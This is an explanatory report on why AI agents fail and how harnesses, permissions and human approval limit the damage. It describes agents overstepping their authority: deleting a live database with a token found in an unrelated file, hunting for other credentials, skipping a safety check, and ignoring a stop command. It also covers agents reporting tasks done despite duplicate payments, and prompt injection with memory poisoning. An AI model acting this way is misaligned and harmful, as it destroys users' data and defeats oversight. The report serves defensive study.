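A text search of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One showed that a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

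### What a failure label explains

Researchers often describe such failures with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from a close study of 150 runs. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
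| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The accompanying collection covers more than 1,600 runs of seven systems, all labelled by a language model. Three human annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), but their agreement was measured on only 15 runs.

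These labels let researchers count failures and compare systems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model. Another model, Kimi K2, repeated steps in more than 90 percent of its successful runs. Engineers also repeat measurements to see whether a repair has worked, so repetition alone is a poor reason to stop an agent.

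Failures with the same label can have different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues found incorrect checking in 44 of their 95 runs. The underlying fault was a bad decision in 16 of those, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. Asking for a claim's source might expose a fabrication, but it would not reveal that the agents were answering the wrong question.

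The failures a taxonomy covers also depend on where its examples come from. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, took theirs from software projects' bug reports and fixes instead of recorded runs. Of 385 faults, 28.0 percent came from mismatched data formats and 21.9 percent from changes in other software that the project relied on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that each hold private information. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise among these agents. MAST also has no label for an agent's failure to discover what another agent can do.

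### When outside text acts as an instruction

The errors described so far can happen by accident, but *prompt injection* is deliberate. Someone places text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will take it as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might tell the shop's software to approve a refund. The software should treat the email only as evidence about the case, because the customer has no authority to approve refunds. But the model receives the email and the shop's instructions as text in one prompt, and may fail to tell them apart.

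Malicious text can arrive through the same channels as an honest mistake. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, revises an earlier list after a year in which the company's security testers attacked working agents. The seven new categories include tampered tool descriptions, agents that claim more authority than they have when dealing with other agents, and screen content that looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent.

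Microsoft's testers found that outside content was the most reliable way to gain initial influence over an agent. They often combined it with *memory poisoning*, in which the injected text enters the agent's stored notes. One successful injection is enough to affect later sessions, because the agent rereads its notes. In another new category, an attacker introduces material early in a session to bias later steps. No single step looks suspicious, so a defender has to examine the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Microsoft describes these attacks as frequent or effective but gives no success rates.

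The most direct defence is to let outside text inform an agent's decisions but give that text no authority to trigger actions. The CaMeL system enforces this separation in software instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks in one benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when one agent uses another as a tool. The separation also does not ensure that outside information is true, so an email with a false delivery date can still lead to a wrong refund even though it contains no instruction.

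### Tracing, rechecking and fixing the goal

Wang, Wen and colleagues also asked which controls could have observed the error in each of their 95 failed runs and acted on it. Three of them address unchecked claims directly:

| Control | Example in the refund case | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each fact came from | Store the name of the field that supplied the date | 36 |
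| Recheck beliefs against the environment | Look up the courier's record before refusing | 41 |
| Fix the acceptance criteria at the start | Do not close the case without a confirmed delivery date | 64 |

These numbers are judgements about recorded runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so the numbers indicate where a control might help but don't measure how many failures it would prevent. A separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agents ignored might have helped in 70 runs.

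Recording sources was the most direct control in 20 runs, which is more runs than for any other control. It works best against fabrications, because a harness can refuse to store a claim that has no source. The record should also list the conclusions that depend on each fact, so that when the shop corrects the delivery date, it can find the note, the rejected complaint and the mark on the customer's account. But a genuine source can still be wrong, as when a warehouse worker enters the wrong date.

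Rechecking can catch that kind of error if it uses independent evidence, such as the courier's record. It takes time and an extra tool call, so it makes the most sense just before a step that is hard to reverse. Kraishan's results suggest that telling the agent to be careful may not be enough, and that the harness should make the comparison itself.

Acceptance criteria help when an agent gradually replaces the task with an easier one. In the HyperAgent run, the harness could have required a record of a completed test before letting the planner end the task. In the Alex Turner run, the criteria were a copied repository and a running server, and messages about waiting would not have met them. But such criteria would not have stopped the agent from renaming its account unless they also specified what it was allowed to change.

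## Unauthorised and irreversible actions, and the technical limits on them

The agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" had a harmless task, and no attacker was misleading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways an agent that is trying to help can do damage. It may *overreach*, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Or it may *misjudge the scope* of an action, for example by treating a database that other people depend on as a test copy.

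Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of such incidents inside the company. It gives these examples, adapted from the log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
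- An agent hit an access error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched settings and configuration files for other credentials, which could have been meant for a different task.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a group of shared computers, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. It could have been somebody else's.

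The requests about branches and jobs were vague, and asking the user one question would have clarified them. With the access error, the trouble began when the agent treated the error as another problem to solve.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured overreach in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as two emails that both fitted the user's description, and came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Eleven models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. When the request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, despite instructions to ask.

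The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 percent of successful runs, but that figure is misleading. The ambiguous tasks had no goal to reach, so every run on them counted as a success. On the other tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs contained an unauthorised change.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. The models overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort). In matched tasks, agents were only slightly more careful when the action would do direct harm, overstepping 17.9 percent of the time compared with 20.8 percent when it would not. Both sets of tasks were designed to tempt agents, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

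The harness can matter more than the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four programming agents on 500 harmless tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across all the tasks, agents in three permissive harnesses overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, agents overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent across harnesses.

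Stating the limits in the request also helped. On one set of paired tasks, the Claude Code agent never overreached when the prompt stated what the user allowed, but it overreached 17.1 percent of the time when the researchers removed that passage. A written limit works only while it stays in the agent's context, though, and summaries of that context often omit such rules. An agent can also break a rule it has read.

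### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence about 30 hours later:

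| What happened | Control that could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| During a routine task in PocketOS's test environment, the agent met a credential mismatch | A harness that stops and alerts a person when access fails |
| It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the disk that holds a database's files | A block on deletions that the user has not requested |
| It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | A sandbox that contains only the files for the task |
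| Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes | A token that works only for web addresses |
| The volume held PocketOS's live data | Separate credentials for testing and live systems |
| Railway deleted the volume on a single command, without asking for confirmation | Delayed deletion |
| Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume | Backups in another place, under another login |

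According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless someone asked for them. The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

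When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its prompt, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one project or one of its environments, but concedes that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Abdelwahab does not describe a token limited to one kind of operation. Even a token limited to the live environment might have allowed the deletion if the web addresses belonged to that environment.

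They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reports the recovery. The deletion did cause disruption, but the lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane first feared.

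People can make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same command, and did not mention an agent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the command bypassed that delay. On 1 May, Railway announced that the delay now applied to the command too (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

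### Destructive actions in successful runs

PocketOS noticed the damage quickly because its customers could not work. Damage is easier to miss when the agent completes its task. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The project built correctly, so the benchmark scored the run as solved.

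A safety audit of 2,518 agent runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. In 97 percent of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many happened late in long runs, when agents were trying to free up space or other resources. A search for suspicious commands would have missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions. Annotators looking for mistakes in the task had marked 54 percent of them as correct, since deleting the wrong directory can still free up space.

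These counts come from one language model judge. A second model judged the same runs, and the two disagreed more about safety than about anything else. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The paper's other figures imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate was between 0.3 and 1.2 percent. At that rate, a company whose agents successfully completed 10,000 similar tasks could expect permanent damage in roughly 25 to 120 of them.

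### Keeping agents away from what they should not touch

The most direct limit is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The service then rejects a forbidden command even if the agent treats the command as permitted. For example, if the agent told to "cancel my job" had been able to cancel only that user's jobs, a wrong guess could not have cancelled a colleague's job.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful because someone must predict what each task will need. If the prediction is wrong, the agent stops partway or, as at PocketOS, looks for another credential. So narrow permissions work only if the agent cannot reach a broader credential. The agent must also be unable to switch off the limit. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

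Permissions are also too coarse to prevent every mistake. An agent that handles customer email needs permission to send messages, and the same permission lets it send the wrong one.

A *separate test environment* has its own data, credentials and copy of the software. The agent works there, and a person or another program transfers the finished changes to the live system. The organisation has to maintain two systems, and an agent confined to the test system cannot answer a real customer or investigate a fault that appears only with live data.

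A *sandbox* isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and usually from the internet. The agent can delete everything inside without lasting harm, because the operator can start again from a fresh copy. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since each new capability must be configured and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Much of an agent's value comes from using email, databases and payment systems, but mistakes made through these connections can have effects outside the sandbox. Developers therefore often combine a looser sandbox with approval prompts or a classifier that blocks risky actions.

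### Previewing, delaying and capping actions

A *dry run* reports what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting the old branches, the agent could have shown the user a list of them with the creator of each. Railway's website similarly collects changes for review before they take effect, but PocketOS's agent bypassed the review by sending its command directly.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a simpler substitute, instructing three models to write out their intended changes before making them. This clearly reduced unauthorised changes in only one of the three. A preview written by a model may repeat the model's misunderstandings, whereas a tool that works out the real effects could expose them. Telling the models to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

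*Delayed deletion* hides data immediately but destroys it only after a set period. It hardly restricts the agent, but the organisation pays for storage it no longer wants and cannot erase sensitive data at once. Recovering the data may also be difficult. In the Railway forum post *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer describes failing to retrieve files from a deleted volume during the 48-hour delay. According to an automated reply, Railway preserves the volume during that period but freezes it. The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the period ends, and a company might not miss a deleted archive for months.

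*Independent backups* give people longer to notice a mistake. They must be stored in a different place and under different credentials from the original data, so that one command cannot destroy both. Restoring a backup loses all changes made since it was created, including other people's correct work, so with nightly backups up to a day's work can be lost. Backups need storage and upkeep but do not limit the agent's useful abilities. Like delayed deletion, they protect data but cannot undo a payment or an email.

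*Spending caps* limit the damage from payments. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $200 per order and $2,000 per day. If the agent misreads the returns policy and approves every request, the shop can lose at most $2,000 before the next day. But a valid claim for $350 must wait for a clerk, and if valid claims total $5,000 on a day after a holiday, the agent can pay only 40 percent of that amount. A rule that refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid would be more precise, because it blocks a second full refund without delaying any valid one.

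### Why restoring an agent does not undo a payment

Suppose an agent sends an $80 refund and the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The agent has no record of the refund, but the bank may already have paid it. If the agent continues from the checkpoint and sends the refund again, the customer may receive $160.

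Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a request. If the program retries, it sends the same key, and the bank returns the original result instead of paying twice. This check can fail when an agent retries, because the model writes the request afresh each time. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a restored agent produces a different reference number, so the bank accepts the repeated payment as a new one. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the new request may also differ in content and form, so calculating the key from the request's content may not help either.

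The obvious precaution is to check the bank's records before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot always work when the service does not accept keys:

1. Suppose the bank never received the request. To complete the task, the agent must eventually send it again, say within 10 minutes.
2. Now suppose that the bank did receive the request but will take 20 minutes to carry it out. For the first 10 minutes, its records look exactly as they would if the request had been lost.
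3. An agent that sees the same records will do the same thing, so it sends the request again. The bank then pays twice.

The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking. Li tested how agents cope in simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. All the models tried to perform each action exactly once, as their instructions required. The six strongest almost never repeated an action when its result was already visible, but did so often when it was not:

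| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5 percent |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds late | 56 percent |
| The network delivered it twice | 74 percent |

In a comparison with four models, letting agents attach a key to every action reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

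Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays were unpredictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour before checking got the right result in 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94 percent of runs were right, and the average run took a minute and a half. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so these reports would rarely have alerted anyone to the problem.

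### When an agent restarts half-finished work

Li caused the faults deliberately, whereas Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for faults that occurred naturally. They used recorded runs in which agents wrote small programs to use shopping, email and other simulated services. A program might put a product in the cart, save an address and then crash while placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again, although the first two actions have already taken effect.

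In a sample of 143 such cases, 30 recoveries did harm, and the agent had not repaired any of it by the end of the run. After weighting the sample to match all the recorded failures, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6 percent of recoveries are harmful (95 percent confidence interval 15.6 to 34.4). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Nearly all the cases involved the shopping service, and one small model accounted for more than half, so the rate for leading agents could be quite different.

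Idempotency keys chosen by the model did not noticeably reduce harm in a 17-case pilot, because the model gave the repeated action a new key. Li's agents handled keys much better, but most ran on stronger models, and they only had to resend single requests rather than rewrite whole programs.

Trofimov and Novikov also worked out how the harness would have performed if it had compared the content of each request with earlier ones. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched actions the task required in 30 cases, 23 of which involved no harm. For instance, an agent may have to add the same product again after emptying a cart.

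A more promising approach is for the harness to assign one key to each intended action and include it in every attempt, as Li suggests. The harness must store the key where restoring a checkpoint will not erase it. Assigning keys is fairly easy for refunds, because "refund for order 1042" describes a single event however the model words the request. It is harder for a shopping cart, where adding the same item twice can be a mistake or what the customer wants.

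### What compensating actions can do

Once an action has taken effect, another action can sometimes offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on an older database technique called a *saga*, which divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. Suppose an agent is exchanging a customer's coffee machine for a better model. It reserves the new machine, charges the difference in price and tries to book a courier, but no courier is available. The harness then refunds the charge and cancels the reservation.

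*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action, such as refunding a double charge, is a new action that needs permission, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. If the double charge pushed the customer's account into overdraft, the refund will not repay the bank's fee. The paper therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

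The harness also needs an exact record of which actions took effect. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. Some systems use a language model to choose the compensating action, which *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises because the model may invent one. Developers can instead pair each action with a compensating one in advance, but they have to do this for every tool, and some actions have no counterpart. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

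If an action cannot be undone, the remaining option is to hold it back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that delays effects where it can, compensates for reversible ones if the job fails, and releases irreversible ones only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. In the coffee machine exchange, the confirmation email would wait until the courier had accepted the booking, so the customer would hear later. Someone also has to classify each action correctly, because the software will not hold back an email that a developer has marked as reversible.

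Holding actions back and compensating for them both help only when something visibly goes wrong. Neither would have stopped the shop's mistaken refusal email, because every tool ran without an error.

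## Asking a person to approve actions

A clerk who read the shop's mistaken refusal email before it went out could have stopped it. Many harnesses rely on this kind of check and show an *approval prompt*, a request for a person's permission, before certain actions. Whether the prompt prevents harm depends on what the person can see at that moment and how closely they look.

### What each form of approval shows and hides

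People can control an agent before each action, before the work begins, while it is under way or after it has ended:

| Form | What the person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The next command or message, before it takes effect | What the command will do, and how it combines with earlier steps |
| Approving a plan | The intended approach, before any work | Mistakes in carrying it out, and choices that come up only during the work |
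| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | Anything that happens too fast or while the person is away |
| Reviewing finished work | The result, and often a record of the steps | Effects outside the result, which may already be permanent |

Commercial products mostly ask the user to approve one action at a time, and most of these prompts show only the raw command on one line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user may learn little from that line about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

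Even someone who understands the command may not know what led up to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the approval request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

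Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, but the agent can make mistakes when carrying out a sound plan. In the refund case, the agent might have proposed to look up the delivery date, apply the 30-day rule and reply to the customer. The clerk would have been right to approve that plan, and the agent would still have misread the date.

Someone watching an agent can catch a mistake only if they are looking when it appears. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent to compare ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the visitors lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the software prompted them and the other because they were watching at the right time. The agent must also stop when told to. Summer Yue's agent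 kept trying to delete emails after she told it to stop. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

Reviewing finished work leaves more time to think, but some actions don't show up in the result. A programming agent can delete data or expose a password without changing the code it delivers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share could differ.

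### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a test of whether people notice a dangerous approval prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

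Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, caught the command. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many routine prompts. If the command's timing was not random, part of the drop could instead have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who read least. Fatigue also cannot be the whole problem, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on.

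The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers might be more careful with a database their company depends on. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch than many real mistakes.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer, which did far better on the same commands, would replace most prompts by default. The study is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often a developer would approve deleting their own data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

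In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts. They could do so without being careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, a much higher rate, so they evidently read plans and have opinions about them. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how well they detect danger.

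Users' settings suggest more strongly that prompts wear people down. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports about users' files. Some of those users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

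In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust. If a harness turns repeated approvals into a standing permission, it may be relying on approvals the person gave without paying attention.

### Confident acceptance of hidden defects

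People who review finished work can take longer over it, but they may still check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately checked less when a task mattered little or the AI had been doing well. Others did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One recalled paying attention again after seeing a citation to an article that did not exist.

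The researchers then gave 36 people, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a mistake that the tests did not detect. The researchers warned them in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

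Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Practice may also have helped. Detection ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants were usually sure of their work even when it was wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nor had most of them skipped checking:

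| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop-off was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. For example, one task required the program to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

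Programming skill helped people think of such checks. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

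### A clearer display that raised confidence

If people check the wrong things, a better display of the agent's work might direct them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this idea in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and records its steps with screenshots.

The aquarium task came from the first study, in which participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

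For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays and asked people to judge finished answers. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a cited summary, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed mainly the process.

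The final study compared the original display with a new interface that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9 percent) | 37 of 48 (77.1 percent) |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
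| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface were about answers that were right. With only 12 people, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the increase in participants' confidence only just excludes zero.

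A plausible reason for that rise is that the checklists repeated the agent's errors. The researchers wrote them by hand and followed the agent's record even where it was wrong, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed that claim with a green check mark. A display built from the agent's own account can make a false claim easier to read without giving the person any more reason to doubt it.

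### Do experienced users supervise better?

People who use agents for months may find better ways to supervise them than answering every approval prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits in Claude Code change with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent.

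Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

The same figures could arise without any improvement in supervision. Suppose new and experienced users are equally likely to interrupt after any given action, and 5 percent of a new user's turns are interrupted. If an experienced user's turns involve twice as many actions, 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, will be interrupted, because there are more opportunities to step in. New users can also object by refusing an approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks and the product's default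 settings may explain part of the pattern.

People interrupt agents for different reasons, and only some of these interruptions could have prevented harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and the user already had enough help in 7 percent. The data do not show how many harmful actions went ahead because nobody interrupted.

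The usage study shows that experienced users remain involved, but not that they catch more of the mistakes that matter, and other studies give some reason to doubt that they do. In the experiment with silent defects, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The usage study's data also come overwhelmingly from software work, where tests can reveal a mistake after the fact. An interruption comes too late once an agent has sent an email or a payment.

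### When approval can work

A person is more likely to consider a request carefully if the harness rarely asks. The harness can ask less often by requesting approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask about four of them. However, a model classified the actions, and a harness that mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one will fail to ask when it should. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a simpler rule in a system for scientific computing. The agent can edit files in the user's project freely, but it needs approval to submit a job or write elsewhere in the user's home folder. Without the limit on where it can write, the agent could change its own permission settings.

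Showing people fewer approval prompts does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

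| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40 percent |
| Approved only what an automated reviewer passed on | 10.0 | 46 percent |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 67 percent |

The people who set rules could choose to allow each kind of action, forbid it, or be asked about it. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action. People felt in control under all three arrangements. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan did not assign everyone in the rules group at random. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, the results show no sign that people used the time they saved to examine the remaining prompts.

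What a prompt contains seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 percent | 8.3 percent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 10.0 percent | 23 seconds |
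| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2 percent | 14.2 percent | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version included a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This statement came from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance (95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more), and it disappeared where the danger depended on a chain of steps.

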